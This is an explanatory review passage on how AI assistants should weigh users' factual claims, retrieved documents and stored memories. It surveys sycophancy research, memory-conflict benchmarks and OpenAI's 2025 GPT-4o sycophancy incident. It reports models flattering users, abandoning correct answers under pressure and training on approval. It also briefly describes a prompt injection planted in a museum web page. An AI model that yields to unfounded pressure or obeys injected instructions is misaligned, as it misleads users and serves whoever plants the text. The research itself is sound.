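With a ratio of 4, the assistant should still answer A, but less confidently. With a ratio of 49, it should switch to B. These ratios are invented, and a real assistant would have only rough estimates. But if it has to pick one answer, it only needs to estimate whether the ratio is above or below 9.

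To decide how much weight a user's claim should get, the assistant has to consider whether the user is in a position to know, how reliable people are on that kind of question, and whether the user's information is independent of what the assistant already has.

On a question with two possible answers, a ratio of 49 means the user's statements are right 98% of the time. That is plausible for someone who says they have moved house, but not for someone recalling a museum's opening hours.

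A developer could measure reliability from past disagreements. For example, 1,000 answers might be based on passages that are right 90% of the time. If users dispute 40 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, they are four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, a ratio of 4. The passage was right in 90 of the 130 disputes, or 69%, which matches the table. So a source that is right 90% of the time overall can be much less reliable in the cases where users object. A user who disputed every answer would have a ratio of 1, however much they knew.

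Each piece of evidence should count only once, so it matters whether two people reached their views independently. Suppose the user adds that a friend also says B, and the friend's statement also has a ratio of 4. If the two reached their views separately, the ratios multiply to 16, and the probability of A falls to 36%. If the user is only repeating the friend, there is one piece of evidence, and the probability of A stays at 69%. In the last row of the table, the user is repeating the assistant and would say B whether or not it was true. The assistant can check for this by rereading the conversation, but if a belief came from elsewhere, it usually has to ask the user for the source.

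### Authority and evidence

A user has authority over the task but can still be wrong about a fact. Suppose a user says the maritime museum is closed on Mondays and asks for a Monday itinerary without it. The assistant should leave the museum out, because the trip is the user's, but it should check the opening hours before telling the user's friends in a message that the museum is closed.

A document can be good evidence without having any authority over the assistant. A museum's website is a good source for its hours, but if the page also includes an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the gift shop, the assistant has no reason to obey. Obeying instructions in a document because its information is reliable exposes the assistant to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model will read. A related mistake leads to sycophancy: the assistant treats the user's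 authority to give instructions as evidence that the user's claims are true.

OpenAI and Anthropic both draw this distinction in their documents on how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, and by default give no authority to quoted text, attached files or tool outputs. A model should treat any instructions there as information. Under the Spec, the facts in an answer to an objective question should also stay the same however the user phrases it.

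Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, similarly says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, the model should take their presence into account but not simply follow them. It also says the model should judge how reliable such material is, for example by trusting an established programming tool more than a low-quality website. These rules establish whose instructions count, but largely leave the model to judge how much weight to give factual claims.

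### Setting a prior instead of a fixed rule

In October 2026, *Don't Pick a Winner* proposed that designers tell the system how often its retrieved context is right, instead of deciding in advance which source it should follow. The proposal concerns conflicts between retrieved text and the model's parametric knowledge, but the same reasoning applies to conflicts with users.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and π is the share of the context's answers that are right, then a system that always follows the context scores 2π − 1 on average. That is 0.8 if the context is right 90% of the time, but −0.5 if it is right 25% of the time, which is worse than never answering. A system that ignores the context gets the same score whatever π is. The average score of any fixed rule is a straight line in π. A system that knows π can change its behaviour as π changes, so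 it can do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value of π.

Measuring how strongly the two sources disagree cannot replace knowing π. AdaCAD, the method that often led models to abandon right answers for wrong passages, gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. In a test with wrong contexts, its weight averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so the size of the disagreement did not indicate which source was wrong.

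The proposed system works as follows:

1. The model writes up to eight short factual notes from its own knowledge about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful. It attaches a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe" to match.
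3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the notes. It reports what the context supports, what it knows itself, and whether the two conflict.
4. Another trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the answers that came from the context to reflect π, then picks the most probable answer, or abstains if none is above 50%.

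The adjustment is the one that Bayes' rule requires when only the prior changes. The selector learned its probabilities on data in which a quarter of the contexts were fully right, so

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 / 0.75]

If an operator sets π to 0.75, the odds of every answer from the context are multiplied by 9, so a candidate at 50% rises to 90%. The formula doesn't lower the probability of the model's own answer, though it should when that answer conflicts with the one from the context, since both can't be right. The system therefore tends to keep the model's own answer.

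The main test uses GRACE, a set of questions with supporting facts from Wikidata. For each question, only the supplied facts vary. The table shows the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for Qwen3.5 35B, with π set to 0.25.

| Method | Right facts | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong | Right and wrong facts together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
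| Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Most consistent of several answers | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Prior-based system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

The system loses a few points when the facts are right and gains far more when they are wrong. In tests that mixed right and wrong contexts and gave the system the true value of π, it beat the best alternative by 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were right. Its lead was only 1.5 points when 99% were right, because following the context is then nearly the best policy.

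The system did less well on unfamiliar material. ClashEval pairs questions with passages of ordinary text, and 89% of the passages contain an altered answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored −29.1, while GenRead, which never reads the passage and often abstains, scored −9.5. The selector gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. An accurate prior can't make up for badly estimated evidence. To retrain the selector, an operator would need labelled examples of the right kind.

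*Don't Pick a Winner* suggests setting π to 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and 0.9 or more for curated ones. It also recommends 0.9 or more for an assistant's stored memories, statutes, internal policies, prices, news and clinical guidance, where the model's knowledge is likely to be out of date. In a test on housing law, where Qwen3.5's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time, raising π from 0.25 to 0.99 increased the system's score from 2.0 to 8.8. An ordinary prompt still did better, at 11.4.

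Like prices and news, a museum's opening hours can change, so the assistant should trust the page over its own memory. It still has to decide whether to trust the page over the user. The user's claims would need their own prior, and probably several, since a prior suited to "I'm a student" would be much too high for "it's closed on Mondays".

### Comparing a model's update with Bayes' rule

Before adjusting how a model weighs claims, a developer needs to know how far the model departs from Bayes' rule. BASIL, a method from Atwell and colleagues, measures this using the model's own probability estimates. Suppose the model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and gives some evidence a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. After seeing the evidence, the model should give the claim a 90% chance. If its estimate is 75%, its error is 15 percentage points.

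To find out how opinions affect this, the researchers attribute a prediction either to a named third person or to the user, and compare both with a prompt that contains no opinion. If the model moves further towards the user's opinion than towards the third person's, they count the difference as sycophancy. The tasks are to predict how a conversation will end, to judge whether an action is moral and to judge whether it is acceptable in a given culture.

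When asked directly for a probability, GPT-4o mini shifted its log-odds toward the user's opinion by 0.40 on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. It shifted by 0.32 when the opinion was a third person's. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 0.55 toward the user's opinion and slightly away from a third person's. Measured by the difference between these two shifts, Llama was much more sycophantic than GPT-4o mini, although both models moved toward the user's opinion by similar amounts.

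The comparison with a third person is reasonable for these tasks, because the user has no special knowledge of how a stranger's conversation will end. But it would give the wrong result for private matters. If a user and a stranger disagree about where the user lives, the user's claim should get more weight.

BASIL's measure of error has a related limitation. It compares the model's final probability with the one implied by the evidence alone, so it effectively gives every opinion a ratio of 1. A justified move towards a knowledgeable user therefore counts as an error. An unjustified move can reduce the measured error if the model had responded too little to the evidence and the user happens to push it in the right direction. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in most of the models they tested.

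A more basic objection is that a model's stated probabilities may not be its beliefs. "70%" may be a plausible number that has little to do with how the model arrives at its answers. Atwell and colleagues reply that they make no claim about internal states. They treat the stated probabilities as commitments, and argue that a model with inconsistent commitments can't support decisions well. That is a good answer when people rely on the numbers, but it is less convincing for an assistant that only gives answers, because the probabilities it states when asked may not predict what it does.

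The wording of the question also greatly affects the measured error. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's typical error was about 20 percentage points when the researchers asked for a probability directly, but 42 points when they asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true.

The effect of training also depends on how the model's probabilities are obtained. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probabilities. The shift towards the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.78 with a single direct question, but rose from 0.51 to 0.77 with five sampled answers per question. Training the model to prefer the more consistent of two probabilities reduced the shift under both methods, to 0.70 with the direct question and 0.34 with sampled answers.

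### When less sycophancy means fewer corrections

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) uses four conditions to test whether training a model to resist wrong claims also makes it resist correct ones.

| Condition | What the model receives after its first answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Accuracy without feedback |
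| Pressure | "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, then "Are you sure?" | How often the model abandons a right answer |
| Evidence | A reference note with information that supports the right answer | How often the model corrects a wrong answer |
| User evidence | The same note, introduced by "I think" | Whether the model still corrects itself when the evidence comes from the user |

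They used four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, little-known facts, fact-checking and mathematics. Here are the averages before any additional training:

| Model | Abandoned right answers under pressure | Corrected wrong answers with the note | Corrected wrong answers with the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
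| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often when the same information came from the user. The source may not explain the whole difference, because "I think" also makes the information sound less certain. Still, the note contained the same facts either way, and a model could have judged them on their content.

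The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the better one. One version rewarded keeping right answers under pressure, another rewarded correcting wrong answers in response to evidence, and a joint version rewarded both.

The largest side effect was in fact-checking. After Llama 3.1 was trained to resist pressure, it abandoned right answers 33 points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones 54 points less often when given the note. Training the same model only to respond to evidence had the opposite effect in mathematics, where it corrected wrong answers 15 points more often and abandoned right ones 12 points more often.

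Resistance training made three of the models less likely to give in on all four question sets. In 9 of those 12 cases, the model also became less responsive to at least one version of the evidence, though some of the drops were only a point or two. Qwen3, which already rarely gave in, became more likely to do so on every set. Joint training worked better, but it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases.

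The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On little-known facts, resistance training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 42 points and made it about 10 points more likely to correct itself. Ma and colleagues also found that the parts of the models involved in the two behaviours overlap substantially, which is consistent with the results of removing weights from two small models. Steering the models' internal activity to try to separate the behaviours brought modest gains on the misconceptions set that varied by model.

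### Rewarding resistance and responsiveness separately

A single reward for good answers doesn't indicate why a model should hold its position in one case and change it in another. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into parts. Each of its questions comes with two contexts that support opposite positions. A user then insists on the original position, with one of three levels of claimed authority. The evidence supports the user in one context, and in the other the model has to disagree with the user to follow it.

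The researchers first record the model's answer to each context without any pressure, and use it as the reference for that context. The reward has five parts:

- resistance to pressure, for not contradicting the reference answer
- fidelity to the context, for a response that supports the reference answer
- consistency of position, for actively taking the side of the context when it opposes the user
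- a penalty for hedging or for agreeing with the user's stated opinion
- factual correctness, for mathematics and physics only

The reference changes with the context, so a model that stubbornly repeated one answer would lose points whenever the evidence pointed the other way.

Averaged over seven models, training raised the rate at which models kept their position under pressure from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The effect was larger on SycophancyEval, a separate test in which the prompt includes a suggested answer that is wrong. All five models tested there followed the suggestion 16 to 17 percentage points less often after training, though Llama 3.1 8B still followed it 55% of the time, down from 71.5%.

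Removing each reward in turn mostly weakened the behaviour that reward was meant to encourage. Without the reward for resistance, answers drifted about five times as much between low and high pressure. Without the reward for consistency, the model distinguished less clearly between opposing contexts.

The detailed results warrant caution. The trained Llama 3.1 has identical scores on factual and opinion questions for all four main measures, which is very unlikely when the questions differ. Another table gives a negative value for an average of probabilities, which is impossible. The tests of removing one reward used the same Llama model, so they may have similar problems. The main measures also rely on the same automatic comparison of texts as the rewards, so the SycophancyEval results are better evidence.

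Mohsin and colleagues treat statements such as "As a doctor, you should agree with me" as pure pressure, and train the model to answer as if the user had not made them. In the worked example, this means setting the ratio at 1. That may be about right when the model has good evidence and can't verify the user's profession. But a real doctor's opinion on a medical question has a ratio above 1, so a model trained to disregard it would lose some useful information.

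### Training on good, bad and irrelevant context

Another approach is to ask the model the same question while varying the context. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark built from 1,000 questions. Each question appears with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The hints come from nine kinds of source, so the results aren't specific to users. Misleading hints made even strong models less accurate. GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of the questions correctly without a hint and 86.1% with a misleading one.

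The SCOPE training method selects questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It pairs the right response with the wrong one and trains the model with DPO to prefer the right one. Each pair appears under all four conditions, and each condition makes up a quarter of the training.

With SCOPE, misleading hints turned 16.3% of Qwen3-4B's right answers into wrong ones, down from 35.0%, and 20.6% of Llama 3.2 3B's, down from 31.5%. Accuracy did not fall under any of the other conditions. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues trained Llama only on misleading hints, the model became slightly better at resisting them but much worse at using correct ones.

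The training data, however, contains only questions the model can already answer, so a model could satisfy every preference pair by ignoring all hints and relying on its own knowledge. The test partly checks for this by including questions the models can't answer unaided, and accuracy with correct hints held up. But to learn a museum's new opening hours, an assistant has to accept information it couldn't have produced itself. Teaching that directly would require training examples in which the model starts out wrong and the hint is right.

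### Changing what the model attends to

Designers can also change how much weight a claim gets while the model is answering, without any training. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* describes SPAE, a method that reduces attention to unsupported user claims and increases attention to supporting documents.

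SPAE first prompts the model to quote the parts of the prompt that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. The model then answers the original prompt with less attention on the pressure and more on the relevant information. For example, if the user's claim would normally get 20% of the attention at some step, multiplying its weight by 0.3 and rescaling the total to 100% leaves it with about 7%. Some recent models have layers that store information differently, and SPAE makes equivalent changes there.

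The researchers tested SPAE on CoPE-Bench, which presents each question under six conditions. In these conditions, A is the correct answer, which the model gives unaided. W is a wrong answer from the user, and X is a different wrong answer supported by a deliberately false context.

| Condition | User claims | Context supports | Counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Nothing | A |
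| Correct user | A | Nothing | A |
| Wrong user | W | Nothing | A |
| Consistent context | Nothing | A | A |
| Conflicting context | Nothing | X | X |
| Wrong user and conflicting context | W | X | X |

With SPAE, Qwen3.5-9B followed users' wrong claims in 6.0% of cases, down from 24.5%, and followed conflicting contexts in 60.2%, up from 50.5%. When the researchers applied the same changes to randomly chosen words, the model followed users more often and contexts less often than with no adjustment, so the improvement depended on identifying the right passages.

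Giving the user's claim less weight worked better than hiding it completely. With the claim hidden, the model followed only 1.9% of wrong claims, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%. When the claim was given less weight, that accuracy was 97.8%.

A prompt alone achieved part of SPAE's effect. In two-turn conversations where the user and the context disagreed, Qwen3.5-9B followed the context 30.1% of the time. This rose to 52.6% with a prompt explaining the difference between contextual information and unsupported claims, and to 75.1% with SPAE. Designers who can't change a model's attention can still use the prompt.

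The benchmark scores only questions that the model answered correctly at the start, so it leaves out the most important case for corrections, where the user is right and the model is wrong. SPAE could make a model ignore valid corrections, and CoPE-Bench wouldn't detect it. In the museum example, SPAE would probably treat "it's closed on Mondays" as pressure and the listing as information, and push the answer towards the listing even if the listing was out of date. That is a fixed rule about which source to trust, and it has the weakness that *Don't Pick a Winner* describes.

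### When the weights are close

With A at 69%, the assistant should usually consult another source if it can, rather than simply pick A. Suppose the new source is independent and right 90% of the time. If it supports A, the probability of A rises to 95%, and if it supports B, the probability of A falls to 20%. The assistant would follow the new source either way, so its chance of being right rises from 69% to 90%. For the museum, this could mean looking for a recent notice on the museum's own website. The system also has to make the final answer depend on the result.

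If no other source is available, the assistant can ask the user how they know, because a ratio of 4 is an average over very different people. Someone who found the door locked last Monday should get a much higher ratio, perhaps high enough to outweigh the page, while someone who vaguely remembers reading about it should get one close to 1. Asking only "Are you sure?" would be less useful, because confident people can be wrong.

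The assistant can also give both the user's version and its own. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested this kind of answer on conflicts between the context and the model's own knowledge. When the context contained a wrong fact, Qwen3.5 with an ordinary prompt gave a wrong answer without warning 69.2% of the time. With the prior-based system, which can report both sources, this fell to 11.1%, and the correct answer appeared somewhere in the output 63.6% of the time, up from 3.4%.

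The system also raised false alarms, reporting a conflict in 12.7% of cases where the context was right. The researchers didn't test whether people notice such warnings or act on them. Showing both versions also leaves the user to decide which is right, which makes sense for opening hours that they can confirm with a phone call, but less so for a question they can't check.

Whether the assistant should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant should answer only when the odds of being right are better than k to 1. At 69%, the odds are 2.25 to 1. That may be enough to suggest a museum visit, but it is far too low to recommend a dose of medicine. In that case, the assistant should say that its sources conflict and refer the user to a pharmacist.

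## Storing corrections and training on them

If the assistant wrongly accepts a user's claim that the maritime museum is closed on Mondays, the mistake affects one answer. If it also stores the claim, the mistake can recur months later in another conversation. If several users share the store, the claim can mislead people who never made it. If a developer trains the model on the exchange, the developer can no longer remove the mistake by deleting a single record.

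Storage also makes it more worthwhile to check a correction, because the assistant can use the result in many answers. In the previous section's example, consulting another source raised the chance of being right from 69% to 90%, which prevents an average of 0.21 wrong answers each time the fact is used. If a check is worth doing only when it prevents at least half a wrong answer, it isn't worth doing for a single reply, but it is if the assistant uses the stored fact at least three times.

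### Updates, contradictions and conditions

Some memory systems keep passages of the conversation, while others use a language model to extract short facts such as "the user is a student". When new information arrives, the system may add a record, change or delete an old one, or do nothing. Later, it searches for records related to the user's request and puts a few of them in the prompt.

Each step can fail. The user may say they have graduated, but the system may keep quoting student prices from the old record. A rumour that the museum has shut for good may replace opening hours that the user had checked. The system may also shorten "it's closed on Mondays in winter" to "it's closed on Mondays".

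*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on these three kinds of conflict. Language models wrote conversation histories for 12 simulated users, averaging 52 sessions and about 204,000 tokens (word fragments) each. In some sessions, the user's circumstances changed. In others, a false statement contradicted a fixed fact, such as the user's birthplace, or the user stated preferences that depended on the situation, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The histories also included similar facts about people the user knew. After each conflict, the researchers asked the system about it.

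| Memory system | Applied a true update | Kept a fact despite a false contradiction | Remembered the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| A-MEM | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |

LangMem was best at applying updates and worst at retaining conditions. A system that readily replaces old records may treat "milk in the evening" as a change of mind about coffee. MemOS had the best average, at 55%, but missed most of the true updates.

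Most wrong answers occurred when the right record was not among the three that the researchers examined for each question. LangMem was an exception on questions about updates. It retrieved the right record for 78% of them but answered only 50% correctly, so having the new information in the prompt was often not enough. On questions about conditions, retrieving five records instead of two didn't help Memobase find the right one, which suggests that it had lost the condition when it wrote the memory. All six systems did worse when more sessions separated the conflicting statements.

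The results for false contradictions are harder to interpret, because the benchmark always counts the first statement as true. A real user who gives a new birthplace may be correcting an earlier slip or a misheard word. Unless something else in the conversation shows which version is right, the best response is to notice the contradiction and ask. The researchers separately checked whether the systems recognised contradictions, and none scored above 25%.

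### Forgetting who said what

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, looked more closely at when a system should change a memory. They based the design of their test, MEMPROBE, on experiments on human memory. Each of its 56 episodes establishes a fact, challenges or updates it, and ends with four questions about it. The episodes cover competing facts, misinformation from unreliable sources, facts the user has repeatedly confirmed, and facts recalled in the conversation just before new evidence appears.

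In half of the cases the system should accept a valid update, and in the other half it should keep its existing memory when the evidence for changing it is weak. The questions cover the current value, the previous value, the source and the order of events. All systems used Gemini 3 Flash to answer from the memories they retrieved.

| Memory system | Correct when an update was valid | Correct when the evidence was weak | Correct on sources and conflicts |
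|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91% | 86% | 65% |
| Cognee | 75% | 88% | 65% |
| LangMem | 63% | 67% | 47% |
| Graphiti | 59% | 66% | 42% |
| MemoryOS | 54% | 66% | 34% |
| Mem0 | 29% | 54% | 18% |

The first two columns include every question about an episode, so they measure more than how readily a system updates a fact. A system that correctly kept a fact but not its source would lose points. This may be why the systems that did well at accepting updates also tended to do well at resisting weak evidence, whereas models responding to corrections within a conversation often improve at one and get worse at the other. In MEMPROBE, how much of the original conversation a system preserves seems to matter more than how readily it changes what it has stored.

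A-MEM scored 88% overall, almost the same as Gemini when it read the whole episode without a memory system. But A-MEM averaged only 45% in MemConflict, so a good result on one memory test is weak evidence of how a system will do on another.

Systems with similar scores also made different mistakes. Graphiti answered 62% of questions correctly overall and LangMem 65%, a difference that chance could explain. But Graphiti correctly gave the previous value 96% of the time, compared with 68% for LangMem, while LangMem was better at giving the current value. After a mistaken correction, Graphiti would therefore be more likely to still have the original fact.

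The worst failure that Ding and Wu found was losing track of who had said something and whether anyone had accepted it. Even with the full conversation, Gemini answered only 66% of questions about sources correctly. To find out how much the memory systems added to this difficulty, the researchers inspected every wrong answer about a source. For each system, six to nine errors came from Gemini misreading information that was available. Missing information caused as few as one error, for Cognee, and as many as 20, for Mem0.

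If a stored claim has no source, an assistant can't judge how much weight to give it and may count it twice. For example, the assistant might store a user's objection as a plain fact, then treat that record as independent support when the user repeats the objection a month later. A record such as "the user said on 3 March that the museum is closed on Mondays; the listing disagreed" would prevent this.

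Corrections spread over several sessions are also harder to use. In some MEMPROBE episodes, one session gave the source or reason for a change and another gave the new value. Using an ordinary search over past sessions, the model correctly answered 29% of questions about these episodes, compared with 79% for the other episodes. Labelling the sessions with their order raised accuracy on the split corrections only to 33%, but supplying just the relevant sessions raised it to 90%. The model could combine the two parts of a correction, but the search often failed to find both.

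### Sharing one user's correction with others

An organisation may want one employee's correction to improve the answers everyone gets. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2026) describes FLARE, a system built at Intel that keeps user feedback in a second searchable collection alongside the organisation's documents.

FLARE processes feedback in batches. A language model reads each comment with the conversation around it and writes at most one factual statement and one style guideline. For example, it turns "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" into "The current president of the US is Donald Trump as of 2025." GPT-4o then merges comments that repeat or contradict one another. When someone asks a new question, FLARE searches the documents and the feedback at the same time. If an earlier question is similar enough, FLARE adds any factual statement from that question's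 feedback to the retrieved text and any style guideline to the instructions.

The researchers tested FLARE on 30 questions about events in 2024 and 2025. With feedback that people had written on related questions, the average score from an automatic judge rose from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5. A more realistic test used 210 comments that, over the course of a year, users of an internal Intel assistant had written after marking an answer as bad. The researchers reworded the original questions to make 80 new ones. FLARE found relevant feedback for 95% of them but used it in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used only two of three product models, but the new answer listed all three again.

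The 61% measures how often the answers reflected the feedback, which is an improvement only if the feedback was right. FLARE gives every retrieved comment equal weight, regardless of how recent it is or how much the commenter knows about the subject. Rewriting an objection as a statement of fact also removes the sign that it came from a user who might be mistaken. Pelc and colleagues plan to rank comments by relevance, freshness and the commenter's credibility. Until a system does this, making it use feedback more often would also make it repeat wrong corrections more often.

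### Repairing the damage from a bad memory

Deleting a false record may not undo its effects. Suppose the assistant wrongly records that the maritime museum is closed on Mondays, moves the user's visit to Tuesday, and later records that the user prefers museums on Tuesdays. Deleting only the first record leaves the second in place.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a method for tracing and repairing such consequences. It starts after something else has identified the faulty memory:

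1. The system uses its logs to build a graph of which memories, claims, plans and tool calls each step relied on.
2. It follows the graph forward from the faulty memory to everything that may depend on it.
3. It keeps any affected item that also has support from an independent source.
4. It deletes the faulty memory, sets aside certain unsupported memories derived from it, and marks unsupported steps as invalid.
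5. It reruns the invalid steps that could affect the final answer, then answers again.

The researchers tested this on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults were outdated records, records belonging to another user, planted false records, and errors from summarising. They counted a case as repaired if the new answer was right, then asked the last question again with the repaired memory to see whether the error returned. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the repair lasted.

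| Method | Answer repaired | Error returned, among repaired cases | Lasting repair, of all cases | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 41% | 20% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Language model decides what to repair | 77% | 12% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace and rerun selected steps | 85% | 27% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace and rerun every step | 84% | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |

Tracing with selective reruns initially fixed the most answers, but repairs lasted better when a language model decided what to fix. Errors returned most often for outdated records, in 78% of the cases that the selective method had initially repaired. On a separate set of 50 cases, most with several planted errors, the selective method repaired 68%, and the error returned in only 6% of those. Rerunning every step worked best across both tests but took about four times as many model calls as the selective method.

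The experiment hardly tested the removal of derived memories. In the 150 cases, the method examined 143 memories that might have depended on a faulty one, found independent support for 141, and set none aside. The check for support is also lenient, because one unaffected source is enough even if it supports only part of a claim, so the record about preferring Tuesdays might survive. The results therefore mostly show the value of deleting known errors and redoing the work that followed from them, not that the method can clean up a long chain of false memories.

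It also depends on detailed logs and on someone noticing the error. Wang and colleagues specified the faulty memories for every method, but a museum visitor with the wrong itinerary would not know which memories were faulty. The method can't undo effects outside the system, such as a ticket the agent has already bought.

### Approval and the GPT-4o update

A correction used in training affects every later conversation with the model, and we have no graph for tracing those effects. The best-known failure of training on user feedback involved ratings, which contain even less information than corrections.

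On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

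Several checks could have stopped the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. That trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward used, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

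Approval records how a user feels about an answer, while a correction records what the user thinks is wrong with it. The two can conflict. Suppose a question has two possible answers, users are right 70% of the time, and they give a thumbs-up whenever the assistant agrees with them. An assistant that always agrees gets a thumbs-up every time and is right 70% of the time. Another assistant is right 90% of the time, independently of the user, but gets a thumbs-up only 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.1 when both are wrong). Training on these ratings would favour the less accurate assistant.

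A correction such as "the museum is closed on Mondays" can be wrong, but a developer can compare it with the museum's website before using it. A thumbs-down contains no specific claim to check, since it may mean that the answer was false, too long or unwelcome. If the developer trains the model to follow corrections without checking them, the model learns to agree with users, much as it would from their ratings.

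The timing of feedback also matters, because a user may approve an itinerary on Saturday and find out on Monday that the museum is closed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch mistakes users discover later, though it would still miss any they never notice. OpenAI also promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

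### Turning follow-up messages into preference pairs

In September 2025, five months after the GPT-4o update, researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University argued that developers should train models on far more of what users say. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, describe a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which uses the content of follow-up messages instead of reducing them to a rating. Its main version works as follows:

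1. A model finds messages in which a user tries again and says what was missing or wrong. These made up 26.5% of user messages in WildChat's ChatGPT conversations.
2. A model revises the earlier answer using the user's message.
3. The revision and the earlier answer form a preference pair, with the revision as the better one.
4. A model summarises the user's preferences from their past conversations.
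5. DPO trains the model to prefer the revision when it has the conversation and the summary in its prompt.

A second version doesn't need feedback on the particular answer. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores how well each would suit the user described in the summary. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with both versions. They compared the first version with an otherwise similar method that wrote new answers without the old answer or the user's feedback. They compared the second with an otherwise similar method that scored answers without the summary. The first column of results shows how often OpenAI's o3 preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original answer in held-out WildChat conversations. The other two columns show results on general tests of how well models follow instructions.

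| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Revisions, with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Best of many answers, any user | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Best of many answers, for this user | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on new answers, even when they were written without feedback. In the WildChat conversations, training on revisions gained 19.5 points, while training on new answers written without feedback gained 13.8. On the general tests, feedback added about a point. Feedback mainly helped the model match the expectations of particular users, as one would expect if much of what users write concerns their own preferences. In a small human study, ten people preferred the answers of the model trained on revisions to those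 of the original Llama 73% of the time.

Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the original answer, and also filtered for overall quality. Training on revisions improved the result on WildChat by about 23 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 without them. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to low-quality requests, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. The usefulness of noisy logged feedback therefore depends heavily on what a developer removes. But the reward model scores how good an answer seems for a particular user, and it can't check facts such as a museum's opening hours. The filter could keep a revision that adopts the user's mistake and discard one that includes a surprising but correct fact.

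To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. A user's "make it shorter" might therefore follow a Llama answer that was already short, which would produce a misleading pair. This mismatch may have caused some of the noise that the filters removed. A company training on its own model's conversations would not have this problem.

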